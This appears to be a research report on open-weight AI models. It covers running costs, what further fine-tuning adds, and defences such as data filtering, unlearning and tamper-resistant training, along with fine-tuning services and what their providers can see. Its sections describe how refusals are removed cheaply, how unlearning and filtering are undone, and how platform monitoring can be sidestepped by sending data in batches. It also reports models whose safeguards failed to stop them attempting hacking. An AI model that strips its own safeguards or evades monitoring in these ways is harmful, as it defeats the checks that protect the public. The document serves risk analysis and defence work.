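With better tuning and constant use, a rented server can cost about the same per token as a hosting service. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on MI355X* measured 1,622 tokens per second per chip, input and output combined, on a programming workload in August 2026. At $4.71 per chip per hour, that is $0.81 per million tokens. (SemiAnalysis calculates $0.26 to $0.36 because it assumes rents of $1.50 to $2.10.) Hosts charge much less for input the server has already processed, which makes up much of the input in such work. Customers of the most-used host on OpenRouter paid an average of $0.41 per million input tokens. At that rate and $15 per million output tokens, hosting also costs $0.81 per million tokens if about 3% of them are output. With a larger share of output, the rented server is cheaper, provided it stays busy.

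An actor without a large, steady workload therefore has little financial reason to run Kimi K3 on rented chips. The remaining reasons are privacy and the freedom to alter the weights.

All these prices go out of date quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had been falling by a factor of five to ten a year. It also reports that much of the progress at the frontier came from models that cost more to run, so the best performance can get more expensive even while the price of matching last year's falls.

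### Extra inference in place of a better model

An actor who can't get a better model can spend more on running the one available, for example by letting it reason for longer before it answers. OpenRouter's page for Kimi K3 includes Artificial Analysis's scores for the model at its lowest and highest reasoning settings.

| Test | Low | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| CritPt v2 (research-level physics) | 13.7% | 62.0% |
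| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 25.0% | 46.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.2% | 93.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 82.4% | 85.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (a newer version) | 12.6% | 12.6% |

Longer reasoning helps most on hard questions that the model can work out step by step. It helps little where the score is already high. It makes no difference on Terminal-Bench 4.0, even though the model fails most of the tasks, so something else is limiting its performance there.

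Longer reasoning can even make results worse, at least in small models. Lasn (2026), in *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026*, tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on a laptop. Switching reasoning on raised the smallest model's score on eight database questions from five to eight. But the largest model wrote only five working functions out of ten, down from all ten, and took 14 minutes instead of 51 seconds. This was one person's test with few tasks, so the exact numbers mean little.

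The other way is to try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack on a company network in one run out of ten. If its true success rate were 10%, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 22 attempts would give a 90% chance. One success in ten runs is weak evidence for that rate. These percentages also assume a fresh network for each attempt, but a real attacker's failed attempt may alert the defenders.

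The formula also shows why more attempts bring smaller gains. The model solves tasks with a fair chance of success in the first few attempts, and the remaining tasks have a chance close to zero. Kimi K3 never achieved full code execution in that test, and the result doesn't show how many more attempts it would need, or whether any number would be enough.

Repeated attempts are most useful when success is easy to recognise. A user can run a hundred programs and keep the one that works, but a novice with a hundred different answers to a chemistry question may have no way to tell which is right. Attacks on software are also easy to check. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were public, but had not yet reached users, into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

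Long reasoning also reduces the price advantage of open-weight models. At its maximum setting, Kimi K3 cost $0.95 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. The closed GPT-5.6 Sol scored two points higher and cost $1.04. Claude Fable 5 scored one point higher than Sol but cost $2.75.

### What fits on hardware at home

In August 2025 Epoch AI asked how far behind the frontier someone would be with a single gaming card. The best one was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 and had 32 GB of memory. Epoch first worked out the largest model that would fit:

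memory needed = weights + text being processed + overhead

Epoch allowed 0.54 bytes of memory per weight, typical of four-bit models, plus about 6.6 GB for a text of 8,000 tokens and 2 GB for overhead. This limited the models to around 40 billion weights. Epoch then fitted one trend line to the scores of the best open-weight models under that limit and another to the scores of the best models of any kind, and measured the average time between the two lines.

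The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, a little over seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Epoch therefore concludes that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year.

Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The allowance of 8,000 tokens was also tight, because reasoning models at the time could average 20,000 tokens of output. Epoch estimates that this output would need 15 GB of memory, which would lower the limit to about 25 billion weights.

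The pattern seems to have held in 2026. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that small open-weight models, even with reasoning switched off, matched the frontier reasoning models of less than a year earlier. In August, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (Willison, 2026). Its 27 billion weights take up less than 15 GB when stored at four bits each. GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion weights, scored one point higher.

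GPT-5.4 is the closed model from early March that GLM-5.2 had matched. If Qwen 3.8 27B was roughly level with GPT-5.4, it was about five and a half months behind the frontier, close to the lag Epoch had found on an earlier version of the same index. The true lag could be longer because of the one-point difference or any performance lost in quantizing the model to four bits.

The result still came sooner than some people expected. Ahmad Osman, a speaker at the AI Engineer conference, forecast that a model of GLM-5.2's class would fit on an RTX 5090 by late 2027, and he called that forecast conservative (AI Engineer, 2026). Qwen 3.8 27B nearly reached that level on this one index within months. However, an index score doesn't measure all of a model's abilities, and a small model has less room to store facts.

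Desktop computers now provide a middle tier between the gaming card and the server. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights, 42 billion of them active for each token, according to Digital Trends' *Meta wants you to run its powerful new AI model*. Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026) reports that it runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each, or on four with 256 GB each, which together cost roughly $38,000. That is less than it costs to rent eight B300 chips for a month.

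### What each actor can run, and who can see it

The lone novice can run something like the smaller versions of Gemma 4 on an ordinary laptop. An RTX 5090 would be able to run Qwen 3.8 27B, but the card alone costs more than the novice's whole budget of $1,000, so this works only for someone who already has one. Once downloaded, the model needs no account or internet connection, and no company sees what the novice does with it.

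The same $1,000 buys much more from a hosting company. It pays for about a thousand tasks of the kind in the Artificial Analysis index, with Kimi K3 reasoning at its maximum setting. But the host runs the model, so every request and answer passes through its servers. It can keep records, block requests or close the account, much as the developer of a closed model can. A request sent through OpenRouter also passes through a second company.

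Renting chips lies between the two. The novice's budget covers eight B300 chips for about 17 hours, and downloading 1.56 TB would take three and a half of those hours on a one-gigabit-per-second connection. In a setup like Lambda's, the customer runs the server, so the rental company, unlike a host, does not handle the requests. It does know who is paying, for which chips and for how long.

The criminal group, with up to $1 million, can afford any of these options. At the lowest listed price, its budget would run eight B300 chips for two years, far longer than the several months it has. It could also spend about 4% of its budget on the four Apple computers and run a model somewhat smaller than Kimi K3 entirely privately. Hosting would usually be cheaper than running its own server, so the main reason to run one is that nobody else can read the group's requests.

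The laboratory could afford inference. Renting the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends would cost about $332,000 a month at the lowest B300 price, or $4 million a year, out of a budget of hundreds of millions. The laboratory could also run the model on its own machines and offer it to others. As a hosting company, it could see what its customers do and would be subject to a clause in Kimi K3's licence on selling the model as a service.

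## What further training adds to a downloaded model, and how far it can be prevented

Anyone who holds a model's weights can train it further, and developers often publish weights for this purpose. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI developer, released its model Inkling with open weights on 15 July 2026, and its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives fine-tuning as one reason for doing so. What an actor gains from further training depends on what the training has to change. Stopping a model from refusing requests costs very little, and getting more out of abilities it already has costs somewhat more. Teaching it a subject it never learned can cost far more than the computing alone.

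### How further training works

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies example requests together with the answers the model should give. A program looks up the probability p that the model assigned to each token of the right answer, then adjusts the weights to raise it. The quantity it tries to lower is the loss:

loss = average of −log p over all tokens

A model that assigned 100% probability to every correct token would have a loss of zero. Researchers use the loss as a rough measure of knowledge because a model with more medical knowledge, for example, predicts medical text better.

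Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. The grader can be software, such as a test that checks whether a program runs. Reinforcement learning takes more computing per task than supervised fine-tuning because the model has to write out all those attempts. The model also learns little from a task it never solves, since there is no success to reinforce.

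Either method can change all the weights or train a small add-on and leave the original weights alone. The usual add-on is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which replaces a grid of weights W with

W′ = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow grid and A a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With B 16 columns wide and A 16 rows high, the trainer adjusts only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many.

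The saving is mostly in memory. Inkling has 975 billion weights, according to *Kimi K3 marks a big shift in AI development* (2026). Training software typically needs about 16 bytes for every weight it adjusts, so changing all of Inkling's weights would take 15.6 TB of memory, which requires 55 AMD MI355X chips. Frozen weights need only two bytes each, or about 2 TB in total, which fits on eight chips.

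Thinking Machines Lab pretrained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens, a large dataset for most purposes, uses 1/450,000 of that amount. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, three times as many as inference:

- pretraining: 6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- fine-tuning: 6 × 41 billion × 100 million ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Even if H100 chips ran at a tenth of their peak speed, the second sum would take about 68 chip-hours, which would cost less than $150 at the interruptible price of $2 an hour. The job would need several chips at once because of the memory it requires, and a real project includes failed runs, but a single run would still cost little. An actor without engineers can also buy the training as a service, for example on Thinking Machines Lab's own platform, Tinker.

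### What is cheap and what is not

Developers add refusals in post-training, on top of what the model learned in pretraining. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, describes safety fine-tuning as a "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath. Removing the refusals requires little data because the model doesn't have to learn anything new. When OpenAI did this to its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, the refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0% and the model kept its general abilities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

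Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, even when the dataset is common and harmless. Some models refuse few harmful requests even before further training. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks on software, and AISI saw only occasional refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Fine-tuning can also help a model make better use of abilities it already has. A model may have learned the relevant facts but still use a tool badly or stop working on a problem too early. A small set of good examples can correct this, because the model has to learn a way of working rather than a new subject. The possible gain depends on how the developer has already trained the model. A base model straight from pretraining has a lot of unused ability, while one that has been through long reinforcement learning has less.

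Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, where each fact appears many times and in many settings. Adding a new subject afterwards requires a body of accurate text about it. A hundred million tokens is roughly 75 million words, or about a thousand books. For a narrow and hazardous subject, finding that much good material is likely to be harder than paying for the chips.

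All three changes are harder and more expensive to make to the largest models. Tse and colleagues expect malicious fine-tuning of frontier open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because serving and training models of that size takes substantial compute and skill.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, August 2025) is the most detailed public attempt to measure what further training adds. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, the team fine-tuned the larger of its two versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They imagined an adversary with strong technical skills, its own specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. That adversary has at least as much money as the criminal group described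 earlier and much less than the laboratory.

For biology, the team used reinforcement learning on specialist tasks and let the model browse the web. They then tested it on laboratory troubleshooting, practical know-how that rarely appears in print, and written questions about the stages of making a biological threat. The released model scored zero on the written questions because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the human experts' 20%. The fine-tuned model scored below the experts' 54% at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built training data to address that weakness.

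Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the removal of refusals and to the browsing tool. The large jump on the written questions therefore mainly shows that testing the released version, with its refusals intact, would have missed ability the model already had. It is weak evidence of how much biology a model can learn from a million dollars of further training.

For hacking, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver must break into a program or decode a file to find a hidden string. Its improvement on harder challenges kept out of training was within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Training could not help by removing refusals, because the original model had never refused these tasks. Web access also helped little, because the fine-tuned model did not try to browse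 in 74% of its attempts and found something useful in 4%. Most failures were in general skills, such as avoiding slow commands and sticking with a promising approach, and OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in these.

The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. An attacker searching public code on a private computer could make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

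OpenAI was most interested in how fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3, a closed model it had released four months earlier and judged to be below its "High" risk threshold in both biology and hacking. Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests, did worse on the other three, and never beat it at hacking. The two scored about the same on average on four further biology tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology at the time, but usually by a small margin. On SecureBio's tests, it led DeepSeek's R1, which also had a browser, by about three to five points. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available for download, and this contributed to its decision to release the weights.

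Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open-weight models, so the comparison with gpt-oss was uneven. This probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added, which makes OpenAI's conclusion about added risk more cautious. Other limits could have led the team to underestimate the added risk. The training dataset was fairly small, the tools around the model were simple, and the team did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. The standard for comparison was also slightly out of date, because in July 2025 OpenAI had begun treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology.

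By late 2026 the result is mostly of historical interest. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in a simulated network attack, without fine-tuning it, and conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. Their simulation differs from OpenAI's, so the results do not measure progress exactly, but an attacker who wants to fine-tune a model can clearly start with a much more capable one than before. GLM-5.3, which can turn software flaws into complete attacks, is a more capable starting point still.

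The method is still in use, although the original result is out of date. Thinking Machines Lab ran its own fine-tuning study to bring out Inkling's worst-case capabilities, and four outside organisations also tested the model. NVIDIA, which hosts Inkling, mentions versions with refusals suppressed "to estimate latent capability with safeguards removed". Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* concludes that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. A weakness of this standard is that the existing models keep improving. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases, each adding only a little capability, could make open-weight models dangerous without any one release failing the test.

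### Leaving hazardous material out of pretraining

If training a model to refuse requests leaves its dangerous knowledge intact, a developer could instead try to keep the model from learning it. One method is data filtering, which removes text on a hazardous subject before pretraining begins.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A program first searched every document for terms from a list connected with biological threats. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and stayed in the training data. A small language model then screened the rest to determine which to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more of the terms.

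The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology that are harmless to publish. A model can score well on such a test without knowing the subject, and always picking the longest answer on this one would score 46%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a version that didn't show the model the choices. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

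O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats, in 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights). The filtered models resisted this training throughout, while safeguards added after pretraining failed after less than a tenth as much training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge either.

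When the researchers gave the models a scientific abstract that contained the answer, a filtered model answered about as well as an unfiltered one. An actor who can find the right document can therefore get around the filter, although O'Brien and colleagues note that such a person could also read the document without a model's help. Casper and colleagues raise the possibility that a model with knowledge of the field finds and combines sources better than one without it, just as human experts search the web better than novices. They know of no test of this in large models.

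Filtering works better when it is more precise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights and used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In the largest model, removing medical words and phrases cut performance on medical text to the level of an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents cut it to the level of one trained with about 1/30 of the compute. The models scored near chance on two medical exams and about normally on other subjects, apart from a small loss in biology. Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew.

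Those figures measure how much the models failed to learn, and teaching them the missing material later takes far less than 7,000 times the effort. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) ran a similar experiment and counted how many tokens of PubMed, a library of medical papers, a filtered model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered one. With document-level filtering, a model with about a billion weights needed 100,000 tokens, or about one book.

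This seems to conflict with O'Brien and colleagues' finding that their models withstood 305 million tokens of further training, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured the loss on medical papers, which a model can lower considerably by learning vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions that require specific facts. That is closer to what an attacker would want, so their result is probably the better guide to how long filtered knowledge stays missing.

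gpt-oss is the awkward case. OpenAI filtered its pretraining data for hazardous material and also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not halved in this way. They trained both to stop refusing, and the two did about equally well in biology.

This is weak evidence against filtering in general, because half of a large biology collection may be plenty to learn from, and the two models may have differed in other ways that affected the result. But it shows that a developer can report filtering its data and still produce a model with knowledge of the subject. Casper and colleagues suggest that success depends on the details of the filter, and complain that developers rarely publish enough about their filters to allow comparison.

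Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, have relied on filtering too. One such model, Evo 2, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the missing genomes and improved some of its hazardous abilities. Nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed, so the experiment can't show how much of the ability lost to filtering they restored.

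A filter also has to be in place before pretraining begins. It cannot change weights that are already public, and a developer who finds a gap in the filter after training may have to pay for pretraining again.

### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensity. Knowledge consists of precise facts that come from a small share of the training documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. A propensity, such as rudeness or a readiness to comply with harmful requests, can emerge without the model learning any particular fact. Filtering toxic text has sometimes made models easier to manipulate, perhaps because they never learned to recognise such text.

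Dangerous biology is largely knowledge in this sense. It has its own vocabulary, so a filter can find it, and most users of a general-purpose model won't notice that it is missing. The model also loses a little of its knowledge of ordinary biology, which is closely related, but keeps most of it.

Hacking is much harder to separate from useful work. Repairing a software flaw and exploiting it both require understanding the same code, and Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence as an open problem for filtering. A filter strict enough to keep a model from understanding software flaws would probably also remove text that makes it good at programming, and programming ability is one of the main things developers sell.

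In the gpt-oss experiment, the model's hacking was limited mainly by poor planning and clumsy tool use. Those skills improve with every better general-purpose model, regardless of what its training data contains about security. An attacker can also train a model to hack without a collection of forbidden text, because reinforcement learning can reward attacks that succeed. Attacks on software are easy to check, whereas answers in biology are much harder to check.

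For these reasons, some developers have tried other ways to reduce hacking ability before release. None of the filtering experiments described here covered hacking, so the case against using filtering for this purpose rests on argument rather than measured failure.

### Removing knowledge after pretraining

Unlearning is further training meant to remove from a finished model the knowledge that filtering would have kept out, while preserving everything else. One widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), works on the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. RMU pushes these numbers towards a random pattern when the text concerns the unwanted subject, so that later layers receive no meaningful information, and keeps them as they were for all other text. A related method, circuit breaking, steers the activations for harmful text away from their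 original direction.

Circuit breaking works, judging by the model's answers before anyone tampers with it. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, it slightly outperformed filtering on multiple-choice questions. It also stopped the model from using dangerous information that the researchers gave it, which filtering had failed to do.

But the knowledge comes back quickly. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles, without targeting biology, was enough to undo circuit breaking. An attacker would therefore not need a specialist dataset, and an honest user could undo the protection without noticing. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the loss on medical text fell steeply almost as soon as they began to fine-tune a model treated with RMU. Restoring their largest model to normal took 13 times fewer tokens after RMU than after token-level filtering. As with refusals, the likely reason is that the method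 blocks access to the knowledge but leaves most of it in place.

O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering and circuit breaking because the two methods fail in different ways. The combination resisted several kinds of attack better than either method alone. It still failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant text.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model falsehoods. They had another AI model rewrite scientific papers on biological threats to make them wrong, then mixed the false papers into the last part of pretraining. This gave no clear protection beyond what filtering provided, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

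### Training a model to resist tampering

Some developers of safeguards use tamper-resistant training, in which they repeatedly simulate an attacker who fine-tunes or otherwise alters the model, then adjust the weights so that the simulated attack achieves less. They hope to reach a set of weights that attackers would have to change a great deal to obtain the dangerous ability, however they went about it.

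The measured strength of these defences depends heavily on who tests them. Casper and colleagues observe that papers proposing them often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best hold for only several hundred steps. The inventors tend to train against a narrow class of attacks, and outsiders can use others. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge or fluency, so developers have little reason to adopt them.

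Glarou and Jaggi moved the defence into pretraining. They filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that changed the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They compared this with other defences by counting how many PubMed tokens a model with about a billion weights needed to catch up with an unfiltered one.

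| Defence | Tokens needed to undo it | Compared with document filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Token-level filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Document filtering with suppression in pretraining | 2.09 million | 20 times |

The advantage of suppression grew with model size, from 3 times in a model with 113 million weights to 20 times in the largest. RMU showed no such trend. The side effects were modest, with almost no loss of performance on general text and somewhat more on biology.

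Two million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data, and a single chip could process it in minutes. Kimi K3 has more than 2,000 times as many weights as that model, so whether the trend continues to frontier size is a guess. The advantage was also smaller on medical exam questions. By the end of the attack, the suppressed model still did worse on them than a model with document filtering alone, but no worse than one with token-level filtering.

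### Tests that include tampering

All of these defences can fail, so before releasing the weights, a developer needs to know how much effort it takes to defeat them. In a tampering test, the tester attacks the model as a capable adversary would, records how much ability returns, and counts the tokens, steps or money the attack took.

Such tests were rare in 2025. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the year's most downloaded open-weight model families, each from a different organisation. The documentation for six mentioned selecting training data for safety, in two cases in no more than three sentences. None of it mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only the gpt-oss documentation included a tampering test. Developers may have taken steps they did not document, but outsiders cannot check them.

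A failed attack shows only that this attack failed, and the results from Wallace and colleagues and from O'Brien and colleagues are lower limits on what someone else might achieve. Small changes in the settings or the data can turn a failed attack into a successful one. Fine-tuning is one of several ways to alter weights, and researchers have rarely tried the others against models built to resist tampering. Researchers also have no agreed unit of effort, so they cannot rank one study's 10,000 steps against another's two million tokens or a third's seven-figure budget.

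### What it costs to undo a defence

Casper and colleagues argue that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a defence can only make this harder. The experiments so far support them. Researchers still disagree about whether the extra work is enough to stop anyone.

The computing needed to teach a filtered model what was left out costs little. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which someone could rent for well under $200. They concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning could easily run thousands more. Their case for filtering rests on the cost of the data. The questions and documents of WMDP, the project behind their biology test, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and those were deliberately harmless. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that a dataset good enough to teach a filtered model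 could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a good deal of expert time.

That would stop the lone novice. The criminal group could pay, but its members are computing professionals and would struggle to tell sound biology from plausible nonsense. The microbiology student in Zhang's example could tell the difference but has less than $1,000. A filtered model therefore helps most against actors who have money or expertise but not both.

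Even this barrier may be lower than it looks. Nobody has measured how the quality of a hazardous dataset affects what a model learns from it, so the estimate of the dataset's cost is uncertain. The dataset also has to be compiled only once. Its owner can then train every later model on it, or publish the altered weights for others to download.

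## Fine-tuning sold as a service and what its provider can detect

An actor without the engineers or chips for fine-tuning can pay a company to provide them. The developer of a closed model, or a partner, can train a version of it on the customer's examples and run that version on its own servers. Other companies let customers train open-weight models on the company's chips and download the result. Customers have no other way to get a tuned version of a closed model, whereas a platform for open-weight models mainly saves them work. The closed model's provider is also more likely to notice misuse, because the model never leaves its servers.

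### What the customer gets and what the provider sees

OpenAI launched a fine-tuning service for its closed GPT-3.5 model in August 2023. In an early update, it reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models with the service. The customer uploads a file of example requests and answers and, once training finishes, sends requests to the tuned model in the same way as to any other model. OpenAI has the whole file before training starts and handles every request and answer afterwards.

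With reinforcement learning, the provider can also see what the customer is rewarding. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud, and its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains how customers supply the grader that scores the model's attempts. The grader can compare answers with a known solution, use another AI model to score them, or run a short program on Microsoft's machines. Microsoft can read all three kinds of grader. It is also trying out a fourth kind, which runs on the customer's own server and returns only a score.

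Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab, is the best-documented platform for fine-tuning open-weight models. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker* describes it as a service for researchers and developers who don't want to manage complex infrastructure. Customers write the training loop, which is the program that chooses what the model trains on and how to score it. Tinker does the heavy computing. In December 2025 it added Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Lineup* listed 22 models in the spring of 2026, the smallest with one billion weights.

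Other companies sell similar services. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* lets customers train Qwen, GLM and Kimi models. Customers write the training loop and own the result. ModelScope, a Chinese platform for sharing models, runs a training service that works with Tinker's own client software, according to Twinkle's documentation. A customer can therefore switch suppliers without rewriting much code.

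The training loop is the customer's program and can send examples in batches as training goes on, so the platform may never hold the dataset as a single file that it could inspect beforehand. The customer can also keep the grader on their own computer. The platform then sees the model's attempts and scores, but not the reasons for the scores.

| | Tuned closed model | Open-weight training platform |
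|---|---|---|
| Identity | Account and payment details, sometimes an invitation | Account and payment details |
| Training data | The whole dataset, before training | Often batch by batch, during training |
| Training signal | Usually the grader itself | Scores, but not always the grader |
| Outputs | All of them | Only those produced on the platform |
| Finished weights | Stay with the provider | The customer can download them |

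### OpenAI's withdrawal and what remains on sale

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, on dates set out in its *Deprecations*. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it shut out those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. They can keep using their tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying models, which was due to happen on 23 October 2026 for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and o4-mini.

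The service had already fallen behind OpenAI's best models. A customer wrote in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that only GPT-4.1 variants and o4-mini, all from April 2025, were still available for tuning. OpenAI never opened the service to its GPT-5 family.

OpenAI gave commercial reasons for the closure. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email to developers in which the company wrote that newer models follow instructions better, that prompting them is now cheaper and faster, and that "We're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning." The passages Sawers quotes do not mention misuse, so the closure is poor evidence that OpenAI had found the service too dangerous to run. The closure still removes one way to get altered versions of closed models.

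Microsoft still offers fine-tuning of GPT-5, but only by reinforcement learning and only to customers it invites. It announced general availability on those terms in May 2026, about nine months after OpenAI released the model. Microsoft also still offers fine-tuning of the older GPT-4o to customers who had signed up by the end of March. It said it would be the only company still offering GPT-4o fine-tuning from April.

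Google went further than the other developers in letting customers fine-tune its best model. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, compared the practices of eight developers. It found that Google allowed supervised fine-tuning of several Gemini models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the institute treated as Google's frontier model. Anthropic allowed it only for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock. Sawers reported in May 2026 that both companies still offered fine-tuning to business customers, but did not specify which models.

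In late 2025, a customer who could tune Gemini 2.5 Pro started with a model close to the public frontier. Customers tuning OpenAI's models no longer get a comparable starting point. Microsoft's invited customers can tune GPT-5, but GLM-5.2, which anyone could download from June 2026, was about level with the later GPT-5.2. By then, an actor who wanted a capable model to alter was better off with open weights for most purposes.

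Demand has also split. Sawers cites Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, who argues that a few specialist companies with their own machine-learning teams and chips now train models more than ever, while everyone else improves the software around an unchanged model. Microsoft has responded to the wider market by adding open-weight models to its fine-tuning service, including Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller gpt-oss model.

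### Who may use the open-weight platforms

Tinker began with some vetting. BGR's *Tinker Is Thinking Machines Lab's First AI Product* reported at the October 2025 launch that applicants joined a waiting list and the company approved users over time, which BGR thought could help keep out people who wanted to build harmful models. Early users included groups at Princeton and Stanford. The waiting list lasted a little over two months, until Thinking Machines Lab announced in *Tinker* on 12 December that anyone could sign up.

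Its replacement is mostly a set of promises by the customer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) requires customers to give accurate account information and confirm that they are not on a sanctions list, that no sanctioned party owns half or more of them, and that they are not in an embargoed country. The terms do not require the company to check any of this. They give it the right, "but not the obligation", to monitor what customers do, by software or by hand, and to suspend an account immediately if it finds a violation or a security risk.

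Thinking Machines Lab's terms rely on customers' own statements about who they are, who owns them and what they want the service for. A know-your-customer check would verify all three. The company may check more than its terms require.

When Thinking Machines announced Inkling 2 Small in November 2026, customers could train the model on Tinker but could not yet download its weights, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. The company planned to publish the weights the following week, once outside testers had finished their safety work.

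This follows Thinking Machines Lab's argument from earlier in the year that hosted fine-tuning is a useful stage between selling a model's outputs and publishing its weights. Customers can do more harm with it than with outputs alone, but the provider can still watch for misuse, keep its own safeguards running and withdraw access. A week is very little time to learn from customers' behaviour, so the outside tests probably mattered more than the monitoring in this case. The original Inkling had no such stage. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the full weights and the Tinker version were both available at launch.

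### An AI agent that audits fine-tuning jobs

Research has shown that customers can use fine-tuning services to remove a model's safeguards. Providers commonly screen the training data, test the tuned model and monitor its outputs. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) examines how much more an AI agent could catch by investigating each job before the customer could use the model.

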